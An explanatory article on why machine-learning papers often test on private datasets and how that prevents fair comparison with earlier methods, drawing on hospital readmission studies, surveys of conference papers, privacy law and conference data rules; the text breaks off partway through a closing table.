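# Why machine-learning papers are tested on private datasets, and how that blocks fair comparison with earlier methods

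## What does a fair comparison between two models require?

A predictive model is a program, usually trained on examples, that outputs a label, a number or a ranking for a new case. Researchers who propose one normally have to show that it does better than an older or simpler method, called the baseline. They run both on cases that played no part in the training and compare the scores. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues trace the popularity of this custom to the 1980s, when the University of California, Irvine (UCI) opened a public repository of datasets and two US government agencies, DARPA and NIST, sponsored research challenges.

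Two models can be compared fairly only if both can run on the same data. Many authors test on a private dataset, which researchers outside their organisation cannot obtain, so nobody else can check the published score or try to beat it. Hospital records are a typical example.

Suppose two teams each build a model that predicts whether a patient leaving hospital will be readmitted within 30 days. Team A works at a large city hospital and team B at a small community one, and each uses only its own hospital's records. Team A reports an accuracy of 89%, meaning its model predicted correctly for 89 patients in 100. Team B reports 90%. We can't tell from these figures which model is better, because the two were tested on different patients.

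The teams and their accuracies are invented, but their patients come from two real studies. Team A has the Shanghai hospital from *Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data* (Shao, Shu and colleagues, 2026), where 8,104 of 62,106 admissions (13.0%) led to a return within 30 days. Team B has the 200-bed Argentine hospital from *Predictive machine learning model for 30-day hospital readmissions* (Halac, Cocucci and Camerlingo, 2025), where 394 of 3,388 admissions (11.6%) did.

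### How a pile of records becomes one score

Each team first divides its records into three parts, a division called the split. The model learns from the training set. The team then tries various hyperparameters (settings that govern the learning, such as the number of decision trees) and keeps those that do best on the validation set. The test set should stay untouched until the end, when the team uses it to compute the score it publishes.

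The reason for the third part is that any finite group of patients has its quirks. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, write the score of a model with settings λ as a sum:

score on the test set = A(λ) + B(λ, test set)

Here A(λ) is how well the model would perform on the whole population the patients came from, and B is how much chance in this sample raises or lowers the result. A team that tries thirty settings on the test set and publishes the best result has selected partly for a good A(λ) and partly for a B that happened to be favorable.

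Teams split their data in different ways. In *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV*, Najafi, Fu and colleagues (2026) put 60% of their data into training and 20% into each of the other two parts. They kept all admissions of one patient in the same part, so that a model could not score better by recognising a patient. The extreme form of this problem is contamination, where the test cases appear in the training data. In *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, Adisa (2026) split by date, so that the test patients came last.

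The choice of test patients can change a model's score. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested one readmission model on New York patients in two ways. The model scored 84.13% on patients drawn at random from the same period as the training data and 80.2% on patients from a later period. The second test is closer to how a hospital would use the model.

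Those percentages are not accuracies, because accuracy is a poor way to score models on this problem. A program that predicted "will not return" for every patient would be 87.0% accurate at team A's hospital and 88.4% accurate at team B's. So team A's 89% is two points better than using no model, and team B's 90% is 1.6 points better. One model in *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (Datta, Cui and colleagues, 2025) was 87.1% accurate but caught only 1.3% of the patients who came back.

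Most readmission researchers therefore report the AUROC, also known as the AUC or C-statistic. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The real Shanghai model scored 0.743 and the best Argentine one 0.64. Another common metric is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a return, 0 for none), where lower is better. Probabilities that are consistently too high or too low worsen the Brier score but don't affect the AUROC. The best model can therefore depend on the metric. Among Adisa's models, XGBoost had a better AUROC than LightGBM (0.696 against 0.689) but a much worse Brier score (0.217 against 0.146).

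Predicting that no patient will be readmitted is a very crude baseline. The usual baseline for readmission is LACE, a score that doctors can add up from the length of stay, the acuity of the admission, the patient's other illnesses and recent emergency visits.

These choices, along with data preparation and any averaging over repeated runs, make up the evaluation protocol. Some fields package a protocol as an evaluation harness, which is shared, versioned software that evaluates every model the same way. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives a three-step recipe for a public benchmark: split the data, let people do what they like with the training set, and rank the models on the test set. Anyone can obtain the dataset, and the task, split and metric are fixed.

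Liao and colleagues distinguish a task, which is an abstract aim such as predicting readmission, from a learning problem, which is one particular dataset plus one metric. Teams A and B share a task but have solved different learning problems.

### What has to be equal

The most important condition is that both models face the same test cases. Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026), in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, show why with a little algebra. Let r be a patient's true risk of returning and p the model's prediction. The expected Brier score is then

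E[r(1 − r)] + E[(p − r)²]

The first term reflects chance, because even someone who knew every patient's true risk could not say exactly who would return. It depends on the patients and not on the model, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two models tested on the same patients. It does not generally cancel when the models are tested at different hospitals. Suppose every patient at hospital A had a true risk of 13.0% and every patient at hospital B one of 11.6%. A perfect model would score 0.113 at A and 0.103 at B, so the one at B would look better although neither could be improved. This is the simplest reason why scores from different datasets cannot be compared directly.

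The models should also have the same information at the same point in time. Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* that full billing codes and discharge summaries often arrive too late to help a patient who is still on the ward. If team A's model reads the finished discharge summary and team B's uses only what staff knew on the second day, a gap in their results may be due entirely to timing. Sometimes the extra information is what a study sets out to test. Jiang and colleagues wanted to know whether doctors' notes predict better than the LACE variables, so it was reasonable to give their model the notes. But the resulting gain comes from the notes and the model together, and a reader can't credit it to the model alone.

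A fair comparison requires calculating the metric the same way for both models, because scores with the same name can be calculated differently. Liao and colleagues give the example of BLEU, a standard score for machine translation. BLEU scores can vary by as much as 1.8 points depending on settings that authors often don't report, while the top two systems on one translation dataset were 0.14 points apart.

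A fair comparison also depends on tuning effort. If team A tries a hundred settings for its own model and runs team B's with the defaults, the result partly reflects the extra tuning. Using identical settings doesn't solve this, because settings that suit one method may badly hurt another. The standard in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is that every method should get a comparable opportunity to perform well. Jiang and colleagues did something similar for their baseline, a modern learning algorithm given the LACE variables, by searching through 100 combinations of settings.

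Tuning all models the same way may matter even more than tuning them correctly. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and compared tuning on the validation set with tuning on the test set, which is forbidden. Tuning on the test set inflated the scores, so comparing a model tuned that way with one tuned properly is unfair. But when they tuned every model on the test set, the ranking barely changed.

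Finally, a fair comparison needs a measure of uncertainty. If each team held out a fifth of its admissions for testing, team A would have about 12,400 test cases and team B about 680. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy a measured on n cases is 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), which is about half a point for team A and 2.3 points for team B. Team B's model could plausibly have a true accuracy from 87.7% to 92.3%, a range that includes the 88.4% of the program that predicts no returns. The formula treats admissions as independent, so it tends to understate the margin when some patients appear more than once.

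Training also involves chance, since many models start from random numbers. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran each experiment five times with different random seeds and reported the median and the spread.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

An outsider who wants to test a rival model on an author's data may find the way blocked completely, partly or hardly at all.

Private data blocks a fair comparison. Shao and colleagues state that their records are not publicly available because of patient privacy and hospital policy. Halac and colleagues offer theirs on reasonable request, which is better, but an outsider still can't use the data until they agree.

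A bespoke dataset is one that authors assemble or filter for a single paper, often from a source that anyone can download. Nakatani and Hashimoto, for example, reduced a public UCI file of 101,766 hospital encounters by people with diabetes to 69,973 patients. Other researchers can rebuild the same dataset if they have the exact filtering rules or a list of the chosen cases, but with vague rules they will end up with a different one. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* describes a review of 28 studies that predicted deaths from the same intensive-care database, MIMIC. When the reviewers tried to rebuild each study's group of patients, their sample size was off by over 25% for more than half of the studies.

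Other data is open only to approved applicants. MIMIC-IV, a later version of that database, holds records from a Boston hospital. Researchers can get it for free after obtaining credentials and signing a data use agreement. These requirements make access harder, but people with no connection to the hospital can meet them, so such data is not private.

A dataset can be both bespoke and access-controlled. Najafi and colleagues and Adisa both started from version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV. Najafi and colleagues ended up with 422,622 admissions and a readmission rate of 20.1%. Adisa left out stays shorter than a day, counted only unplanned returns, and ended up with 415,231 admissions and a rate of 18.0%. Their best AUROCs, 0.743 and 0.696, come from different patients, different splits and different definitions of the outcome. But any approved researcher could run both methods on one of the two versions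 to see which performs better, which nobody can do for teams A and B.

Researchers can compare models on a hidden test set even though its answers are deliberately kept secret. The organisers of GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests, publish the questions but keep the answers on a server, which scores the predictions researchers submit. Anyone can therefore get a score on the same cases under the same rules, which private datasets generally don't allow.

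### Three ways to put a new method beside an old one

Say team A wants to show that its model beats team B's. It can test team B's method on its own patients, either by re-running team B's released code or by re-implementing the method, which means writing new code from the published description. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) found that re-implementation fails more often than it succeeds. A simple points score like LACE is easy to re-implement because the published formula is the whole model, but the new data may still lack some of the inputs. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* applied a similar score, HOSPITAL, to records that lacked two of its inputs, the haemoglobin and sodium levels at discharge, and had to leave them out.

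Team A can instead test its method on published data that earlier researchers have used. Jiang and colleagues did this in addition to their tests on private data, training their model to predict readmission on MIMIC-III.

The remaining option is to copy a published number, as when team A puts team B's 90% in its own results table without measuring it. Adisa's baseline, an AUROC range of 0.60 to 0.68 for LACE, is copied from earlier literature. Copying is fair if the new model ran on the same test cases under the same protocol, which is how most benchmark tables are compiled. Otherwise, it can be badly misleading.

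Najafi and colleagues provide both kinds of comparison. Their model scored 0.741, almost four points above the 0.704 that an earlier team had reported for a model without clinical notes, on a different selection of patients. They also tested inputs modeled on that team's pipeline, using the same learning algorithm and patients as for their own model. That version scored 0.736, which cut the lead to half a point. They acknowledge that the copied figure is not a controlled comparison.

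How a new model can be fairly compared with an earlier one depends on which artefacts, such as code and data, the earlier paper's authors released. Gundersen and colleagues sort papers into four levels: description only, description and code, description and data, or all three.

| Way of comparing | What the earlier authors must have released | What the new authors supply |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run the old method on the new data | Code, plus the trained weights if the new authors want the original model and not a retrained one | Their own data |
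| Re-implement the old method on the new data | A description complete enough to rebuild the data preparation, the model and the tuning | Their own data and fresh code |
| Run the new method on published data | The data, the exact split and the definition of the metric | Their own method |
| Copy the old number | The score, plus enough detail to confirm that the test cases and protocol match | A score for the new method on those same cases |

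Having the old model's prediction for each test case also helps with the last two rows. The new authors can then compare the models patient by patient and put a margin of error on the difference. Najafi and colleagues could not test whether their lead over the copied score was statistically significant, because the earlier team had published it without its variance.

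## How many papers are tested only on data nobody else can get?

The share of papers tested only on private data depends heavily on the field. At the main machine-learning conferences, about one paper in ten used no open data in 2024. In medical machine learning the share is probably nearer half, and one published estimate is as high as three quarters. Nobody has counted machine learning as a whole. Among the researchers who counted parts of it, some read every paper themselves, one team searched for the names of well-known datasets, and another had a language model read the papers. The choice of method can change the result by 15 percentage points or more.

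### The main machine-learning conferences

The largest count is in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), which covers the 56,800 main-track papers published at five leading conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) from 2014 to 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the text of each paper to answer a fixed list of questions, with a supporting quotation for each answer. It classed 52,328 papers as empirical, meaning that they reported experiments, and the percentages are based on these.

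In 2014, 32% of the empirical papers used no open dataset. By 2024 the figure was 9%. Papers with both open data and open code went from 11% to 64%. Subtraction gives the remaining combinations, which determine what an outsider can do with a paper:

| What the authors provided | 2014 | 2024 | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open data and code | 11% | 64% | Run the old method on new data, or a new method on the old data |
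| Open data only | 57% | 27% | Run a new method on the old data |
| Code only | 2% | 5% | Run the old method on new data |
| Neither | 29% | 4% | Rebuild the old method from its description |

(The 2014 column adds up to 99% because of rounding.)

The share of papers without open data fell between 2014 and 2024, but the number of such papers rose from about 350 to about 1,000 because the conferences grew tenfold.

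A paper counted as using open data if at least one of its datasets was a well-known public one or came with a link, a permanent identifier or a formal citation. Data available only on request did not count. Halac and colleagues, who offer their Argentine hospital records on request, would therefore be classed as using private data, while any paper that cited MIMIC-IV would be classed as using open data. A paper that reports its main result on company data would also count as open if it added a small public test. The rule could also misclassify a paper as private if it used a public dataset without saying where it came from.

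Authors who used open data often didn't report how they split it for training and testing, so others cannot safely reuse their results for comparison. At AAAI in 2014 and 2016 and IJCAI in 2016, only 28.5% of purely academic papers and 34.2% of those with an industry author documented the split. Across all five conferences, the share of papers documenting it rose by about 2.2 percentage points a year up to 2018 and by 0.4 points a year afterwards, while the share with open code rose by four to six points a year.

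Coakley and colleagues checked a language model's reading of 56,800 papers by labelling 160 randomly chosen papers by hand. Their published error rates imply that they found 41 papers without open data (a group that includes theoretical papers, which have no data to share). The model found 36, missing seven of the 41 and wrongly adding two others. If it made mistakes at the same rate among the 2024 papers, the true share without open data that year would be nearer 14% than 9%. Seven papers are a weak basis for a correction, but the model probably does undercount papers without open data.

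The language model's undercount of papers without open data was probably larger for the older papers. The team refined its questions on 400 AAAI and IJCAI papers from 2013 to 2016 that people had already labelled. Of the 325 empirical papers among them, 154 (47%) had no open data. For nearly the same conferences and years, the language model's estimates were 32% for academic papers and 37% for papers with an industry author. The share may therefore have fallen more steeply since 2014 than the headline figures suggest, starting higher and ending somewhat higher.

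### Medicine

For *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers*, Heller, Rickman and colleagues (2019) read 500 papers from the main conference on medical image computing. They randomly selected 100 accepted papers that used machine learning on images from each year between 2014 and 2018. Of the 500, 271 (54.2%) used only private data. The yearly share fell from 64% in 2014 to 44% in 2018, with an unusually high figure in 2017 that they could not explain.

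With 100 papers a year, each yearly figure has a margin of error of almost ten points. The 20-point fall is still too large to attribute to chance. But the data end eight years ago, so 54% can't be taken as the current figure for the conference.

Heller and colleagues also found that only 15 of the 309 papers that used their own data made those data public, and only 36 of all 500 papers released code. Even if all 36 were private-data papers, at least 235 papers, or 47% of the sample, gave outsiders neither data nor code. At the five general conferences, the same figure was already down to 29% in 2014.

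The best source on more recent work is *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026), which covers 2,610 papers on AI in healthcare from 2018 to 2024. Of these, 528 came from three specialist conferences (CHIL, ML4H and MLHC) and 2,082 from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Software searched each paper for the names of well-known public datasets, such as MIMIC and UK Biobank, and looked the paper up on Papers With Code, a site that links papers to datasets. Papers without a match counted as using private datasets. By this measure, roughly 65 to 75% of the papers used private datasets over the period.

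That figure is almost certainly too high, because no list of dataset names is complete. Wu and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand. The search had matched 10 of them with a public dataset, nine correctly. But 15 of the 30 had used public data, so the search missed six. The estimated rate of public data use in these papers was 33%, while the true rate was 50%.

If the search missed public data equally often in the full collection, the private share would be about 48 to 62%, not 65 to 75%. This correction is rough because, with only 30 papers, the true rate of public data use could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

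Readers are most likely to repeat a different figure. Wu and colleagues write in their abstract that 74% of papers "still rely on private datasets or do not share their code". A paper that uses only public data still counts toward the 74% if its code isn't shared, so the figure is a poor measure of how many papers rely on private data.

The 74% figure doesn't quite work as a combined total either. The share of papers that meet at least one of two conditions can't be smaller than the share that meets either one alone. In the same study, only 24% of the papers with any citations had code available, which leaves 76% without, and the hand check found a similar 23% sharing code. The combined share should therefore be above 74%, perhaps well above, unless the figures cover slightly different sets of papers. The separate estimate and the hand check are better sources for the private-data rate than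 the 74% figure.

### Two smaller fields

Some of the highest rates come from specialised topics where only a few dozen groups publish. One is reviewer assignment, which means software that matches submitted papers with suitable referees. Jovanovic and Bagheri (2023), in *Reviewer Assignment Problem*, reviewed 26 studies from 2016 to 2021. Only six used one of the two public datasets that already existed. Three contributed new public datasets, and 18 built their own and did not release them. (These groups overlap, so they add up to more than 26.)

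The researchers mostly assembled their data from digital libraries such as DBLP and from conference proceedings, and none of it includes people's medical histories. Many of these datasets are therefore custom-built, and an outsider could at least approximate them.

The two public alternatives were small and more than 15 years old. One held 148 papers and 364 reviewers from a 2006 conference, and the other held 73 papers and 189 reviewers. Shared data alone would not have made the scores comparable, because 19 of the 26 studies used only metrics designed for their own approach. Jovanovic and Bagheri had also excluded studies that tested on toy examples or had no baseline, so these 26 were presumably among the better evaluated ones.

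The other field is the prediction of mobile network performance, such as data rates and delays. Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks*, surveyed 151 studies and found that 33 provide data and 13 provide code. That is 22% and 9% of the studies. (The survey prints slightly lower percentages, apparently because it divides by 160, the total when it counts studies by type of data.)

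This count is based on what authors released. A team that tested on somebody else's public data and released nothing new could be among the other 118 studies, so the share with private data is at most 78% and may be much lower. Outsiders could also regenerate simulated data with the right software and settings, and the survey lists 58 uses of simulated data and 94 of real measurements. In work on network reliability, 16 studies used simulation and six used measurements, because serious failures are rare and expensive to record.

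### Why the rates differ

Part of the explanation is the kind of images each field uses. Researchers who classify everyday photographs can all use ImageNet or CIFAR, two large public image collections. Heller and colleagues suggest that a handful of benchmarks could not serve all of medical imaging, because it covers many kinds of scan and many things to look for in each. They add that collecting medical images takes a lot of work relative to inventing a method, and that ethics rules and the risk of exposing patients make the images harder to release.

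But privacy can't be the only reason papers use private data, because the use of public data varies widely within medicine. By Wu and colleagues' measure, about 60 to 70% of papers at the three health conferences used public data, compared with 25% of the papers from PubMed, though both groups face similar privacy concerns. In research on reviewer assignment, most researchers did not share their datasets even though they drew largely on public sources.

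A more likely difference is whether a field has a common dataset that authors expect each other to use. Health researchers at the specialist conferences have MIMIC, which more than 28% of recent ML4H papers used, so this one database accounts for a large part of the gap. Reviewer assignment had no such dataset, and each group made its own.

The counts don't support the idea that companies are the main source of private datasets. In Wu and colleagues' sample, papers written entirely by industry authors mentioned public datasets more often than academic papers did. This is probably because Wu and colleagues classed research hospitals as academic, and hospitals have patient records while most software companies don't. Coakley and colleagues compared academic and industry papers from the general conferences on seven kinds of documentation, including open data, for each year and conference. Industry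 papers came out ahead in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, a difference that chance could easily produce. Industry papers have led since 2018, which may mean that companies now publish fewer papers, and mostly ones they are happy to document.

### Have checklists helped?

Conferences have tried to speed up the move to open data with reproducibility checklists, forms on which authors state whether they provide code, data and other details. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI in 2021, and ICML in 2023. ICLR has invited an optional statement since 2022. The rise in open data began before these measures. Papers with both code and data overtook papers with neither around 2017. The share of papers with open data grew by 3.5 percentage points a year up to 2018, and by only 1.3 points a year from 2019.

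Coakley and colleagues tested more systematically whether checklists accelerated the improvement. For each of their seven kinds of documentation at each of the five conferences, 35 combinations in all, they fitted one trend line to the years before the checklist and another to the years after. If checklists made no difference, the second line should have been steeper than the first in about half of the combinations by chance. It was steeper in 15 of the 35, so they found no evidence that checklists had this effect.

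This doesn't show that checklists do nothing. The open-data share had already reached about 90%, so its growth would have slowed from 3.5 points a year with or without a checklist. The "after" line for ICML covers only two years, 2023 and 2024. Coakley and colleagues also say they could not control for the possibility that authors choose where to submit partly because of the checklist.

One item, the description of the hardware, did spread faster at all five conferences. At NeurIPS the share of papers that included it had been growing by 0.8 points a year, and after the checklist it grew by 11.7. Authors can satisfy that item by adding a sentence, but releasing hospital records requires the hospital's agreement.

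Firmer rules may achieve more. Heller and colleagues point to the journal PLOS ONE, which in 2014 began to require a data availability statement in every paper. Almost no articles had one in 2013, but by 2015 more than half had one saying that the data were in the article or in a repository. Some authors were probably declaring data they would have shared anyway, so actual sharing probably rose by less. Heller and colleagues wanted MICCAI to adopt the same rule, but would have let authors withhold their data if they stated a legitimate reason.

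### Do papers on public data get more citations?

Heller and colleagues found that MICCAI papers with public data received 60.8% more citations a year than papers with private data alone, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 28.1% to 110.2%. Free access and released code are also associated with more citations, so they divided the papers into four groups by these two factors, compared public with private data within each group, and averaged the results. They also capped the citation rate at 50 a year, which affected two papers, to limit the influence of very highly cited papers.

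Wu and colleagues report a bigger gap. Papers that combined public data with shared code had on average 110% more citations than papers with neither. They describe no adjustment for other factors, which their sample badly needs. Conference papers used public data and shared code more often than PubMed papers, and the team counted citations with a PubMed tool for the PubMed papers but with Semantic Scholar or Google Scholar for the conference papers. Google Scholar in particular tends to find more citations for the same paper, so part of the 110% could come from the counting. Most of the papers also had fewer than ten citations, so a few highly cited ones can raise an average a lot.

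Wu and colleagues nevertheless present the gap as a benefit of openness, writing that reproducibility "significantly enhances the impact of the work". Heller and colleagues, however, make no causal claim, mainly because they could not account for authors' reputations. Well-known teams attract citations whatever data they use, and they may also be more likely to work on public benchmarks.

The topic could have the same effect, because a problem that interests many people is more likely to have a public dataset, and a paper about it will have more readers. Using a public dataset could also plausibly bring a paper citations directly. Researchers who test on the same dataset need earlier scores to compare with, and they cite the papers those scores come from. Neither study compared papers by similar teams on the same problem, which would be needed to separate this effect from those of reputation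 and popularity.

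## Why do authors test on their own data?

A reason for keeping data private doesn't always justify testing only on that data. A hospital may be unable to publish its patients' records, but its researchers can also test their model on MIMIC-IV, or run an older method on their own data. It therefore helps to ask whether each of the usual reasons explains why the data is private, and whether it explains why the paper contains no other comparison.

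### Patient privacy

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits what hospitals and insurers can do with records that identify patients. Outside researchers can get such records if the patients authorise it or an ethics or privacy board waives that requirement. The main alternative is for the hospital to de-identify the records, either by deleting 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and all dates more exact than a year, or by having a qualified expert confirm that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

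Deleting the dates would ruin a readmission study, because nobody could tell who came back within 30 days. A hospital can avoid this by labelling each patient as readmitted or not before it deletes the dates. The team behind MIMIC instead moved all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which hides when the patient was in hospital but keeps the gaps between visits. HIPAA also lets hospitals give researchers who sign a data use agreement a "limited data set", which keeps the real dates but omits names and other direct identifiers.

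The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection, so organisations need a specific legal ground to use it, such as explicit consent or a research exemption with safeguards. The GDPR has no fixed list of identifiers to delete. Data falls outside the regulation only if nobody could reasonably trace it back to a person, so replacing names with codes usually isn't enough while the hospital keeps the key. A file stripped of every identifier on HIPAA's list may still count as personal data in Europe.

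Wu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes re-identify patients from de-identified records, and they cite a finding that over 89% of patients oppose sharing their data for secondary use. Artificial records would avoid both problems, but Wu and colleagues warn that these often leave out rare diseases and unusual combinations of treatments, so a model that does well on them may fail on real patients.

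These are good reasons for a hospital not to put its records on a website, but weaker reasons for refusing everyone, since MIMIC gives approved researchers access to real hospital records. They also don't explain why authors withhold code. Wu and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer detection model from Google, whose developers reported that it outperformed human experts. Wu and colleagues count its data as private, meaning outsiders can't check the published score. Critics also complained that the developers had released no code and too few details for other hospitals to reliably rebuild the method and try it on their own scans.

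### Commercial secrets

Companies have a similar problem with user records. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by about 650,000 people, with numbers in place of names. Within days, reporters at the *New York Times* had identified one of them, a widow in Georgia, from her searches, and AOL withdrew the file. The organisers of RecSys, a conference on recommender systems (programs that suggest films, products or news), accept in their 2026 *Call for Contributions* that user data may be confidential, and they encourage authors to share anonymised versions.

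Other company data identifies nobody but would help rivals or criminals. Google, for example, didn't publish its chip designs when it announced the chip-placement method that later caused a dispute. Fraudsters could use a bank's fraud records to learn what it notices.

One compromise is to publish the data in a form that hides sensitive details. Researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles and the payments company Worldline released records of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, after replacing almost all the original columns with mathematical combinations of them. Anyone can compare ordinary classifiers on this file, but a method that needs to know the shop or the country can't run on it.

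Academics worry about competitors too. Crick, Hall and Ishtiaq (2015), in *Reproducibility in Research*, describe scientists who withhold their code because a larger group could use it to overtake them in an area they opened up. The same fear plausibly applies to data, which can take much longer to collect than code takes to write.

Protecting a competitive advantage is a weaker excuse for withholding data than protecting patients' privacy, because a company also benefits when nobody can check its score. But companies don't have to publish, so if conferences banned private data, they might get fewer papers from industry and very little extra public data.

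### No public dataset fits

Public datasets sometimes lack the information that a new method needs. In *Towards Benchmarking Foundation Models for Tabular Data With Text*, Mráz, Das and colleagues (2025) looked for tables that combine ordinary columns with free text, such as a product's price next to its description. Standard table benchmarks almost never include text. An earlier collection for this purpose, CARTE, had 51 datasets, but Mráz and colleagues judged at most 11 suitable. They searched three large public repositories (UCI, OpenML and Kaggle) and finished with 13 datasets.

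The missing text can make a big difference. TabPFNv2, a pretrained model for tables, scored higher with the text columns than without them on 12 of the 13 datasets. On the Spotify dataset, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 81.5%. These gains are somewhat inflated, because Mráz and colleagues chose datasets with informative text and reported the best of several ways of turning it into numbers. Still, the usual benchmarks couldn't have shown any gain from text.

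A gap like this is a good reason to build a new test, but the new test can still be public. Mráz and colleagues released scripts that fetch their datasets, and they left out hospital records such as MIMIC-III because not everyone can get them easily.

In other cases a public test exists but doesn't match the setting where people will use the model. MMLU, for example, is a popular set of exam questions for large language models. In *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*, Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025) report that 28% of its questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9% of the questions requiring geographic knowledge concern North America or Europe. A machine translation into Slovenian would contain the same questions, so a high score on it would be weak evidence that a model knows what Slovenian users need it to know.

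ITALIC, an Italian benchmark, avoids translation by taking its 10,000 questions from exam materials that Italian public bodies offer. But Vintar and colleagues point out that a test for one language typically can't be used to compare a model's abilities across languages, whereas parallel translations can.

Another complaint is that public datasets are too old or too small to tell good methods apart. Researchers working on reviewer assignment could reasonably say this of their two public datasets, and it was a fair reason to collect better data. But if they had also reported a score on one of the old datasets, readers could have compared the new methods with earlier ones.

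### Releasing data takes work

Some datasets are probably private because their creators never got round to publishing them. Heller and colleagues found that very few MICCAI authors who used their own data released it. Crick and colleagues say that the pressure to publish quickly and start the next project discourages researchers from maintaining their software. They admit that they too have promised code and then moved on.

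Publishing a dataset takes work. The 2026 NeurIPS rules, for example, require authors to put a new dataset on a site that will keep it available for the long term, and to describe it in a machine-readable format called Croissant, with details such as known biases and sensitive information. If the data takes up more than 4 GB, they must also supply a small sample. All of this is due on the same day as the paper.

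Medical researchers also have to deal with ethics and licensing, and their institutions must make some of the decisions. MICCAI's *Data, Licensing & Ethics 101*, a guide for people who publish medical imaging datasets, doesn't count data as open if people have to email someone before they can download it.

Researchers often complain that they get little credit for work on datasets, but that is changing. NeurIPS publishes dataset papers in the same proceedings as other papers. MICCAI has a scheme called Open Data 2026 for papers about datasets, and authors can restrict access to the data as long as reviewers can see it. RecSys accepts papers of up to four pages that describe a new public resource.

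NeurIPS tells its reviewers that a dataset isn't enough on its own to earn credit, and that authors must explain what claims other researchers could test with it. So a team that collected records to build one readmission model would have to write a rather different paper to get credit for the records. That is an understandable reason not to publish the data, but a poor reason to skip a test on somebody else's public data, which is often less work.

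### Picking a test that the new method wins

Authors who choose their own test can choose one that suits their method. Crick and colleagues complained that, in research on software tools, authors include just "enough benchmarks" to beat the competition. They compared this to beating the sprinter Usain Bolt by making him race in a winter overcoat and the wrong size of shoes. This was the opinion of three experienced researchers, who didn't count how often it happens.

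A team can report a misleading win without deliberately cheating. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as an old one, so each has an even chance of winning on any dataset. A team that tries five unrelated datasets has a 1 − (1/2)⁵ = 97% chance of winning on at least one. If it publishes only that result, the new method will look clearly better. Readers who know the field may notice if the usual public benchmarks are missing, but nobody outside the team knows how many private datasets it tried.

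Direct evidence is hard to get because a critic has to see the data first. Mráz and colleagues found a likely case in CARTE, the name of both a model and a collection of 51 datasets. They found that the makers had prepared the data with manual steps that differed for each dataset and seemed to favour the CARTE model.

Mráz and colleagues' own benchmark raises the same question. Two of them helped to develop TabPFNv2, and a version of TabPFNv2 had the best score with text on 12 of the 13 datasets. The model also strained their hardware's memory, and they limited every test to 3,000 rows, although four of the datasets have more than 90,000. This may have held back XGBoost, one of the rivals, which can learn from far larger tables. They were open about all this, and anyone who thinks the limit mattered can download the datasets and repeat the test with more rows, which would be impossible if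 the data were private.

Wanting to beat earlier methods doesn't justify testing on private data. But readers can't tell this motive from legitimate ones, because an author who picked a favourable dataset can truthfully say that it contains confidential records.

### Tests that leak into training data

Developers of large language models have another reason to keep test data private. They train their models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, so published test questions and answers can end up in the training data. A model may then recall an answer without working it out. Vintar and colleagues think this is a risk with COPA, a 2011 set of questions about cause and effect, because it is old and popular.

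One remedy is to keep changing the questions. The team behind LiveBench, a public benchmark, takes new questions from recent sources and updates the test every month. Another is to keep the test inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, includes a test of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day.

Outsiders can usually pay to use a model like this and test it on any public benchmark or their own questions. But they can't judge how hard OpenAI's 20 problems were, check the grading or find out how a rival's model would have done. OpenAI could run a rival's model on the problems, but it would have to send them to the rival's servers, which would partly defeat the purpose of keeping them secret. Internal scores are therefore most useful for comparing a company's own successive models, as long as the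 test stays the same.

Keeping a test set secret also doesn't stop the company's own developers from tuning on it. They are in effect doing so if they keep adjusting a model until its internal score goes up.

NeurIPS (2026) lets authors keep part of a new benchmark private to avoid contamination, but the public part must be their main contribution. They can also publish a test set collected in the same way as the private one. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public questions before.

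The fear of contamination, where test data ends up in a model's training data, is a good reason to keep some of a test private. It hardly applies to a hospital readmission model that a team trains from scratch on its own patients, because the team knows exactly what is in the training data.

### What conferences allow

The rules depend on the track as much as on the conference. The table below shows rules for 2026, including those for the *Research Track* at KDD (a large data science conference), the *Applied Data Science Track* at ECML-PKDD and the *Industry Track* at ACL, which is for language technology. It also includes the rules of two medical imaging conferences, MICCAI and the smaller MIDL, with MIDL's taken from its *Call for Papers*.

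| Conference and track | Rule on private data |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS, evaluations and datasets | Authors of a new dataset must give reviewers access at submission and publish the data if the paper is accepted |
| RecSys, reproducibility | Organisers reject papers without the relevant code and data |
| RecSys, main track | Organisers encourage authors to share anonymised data |
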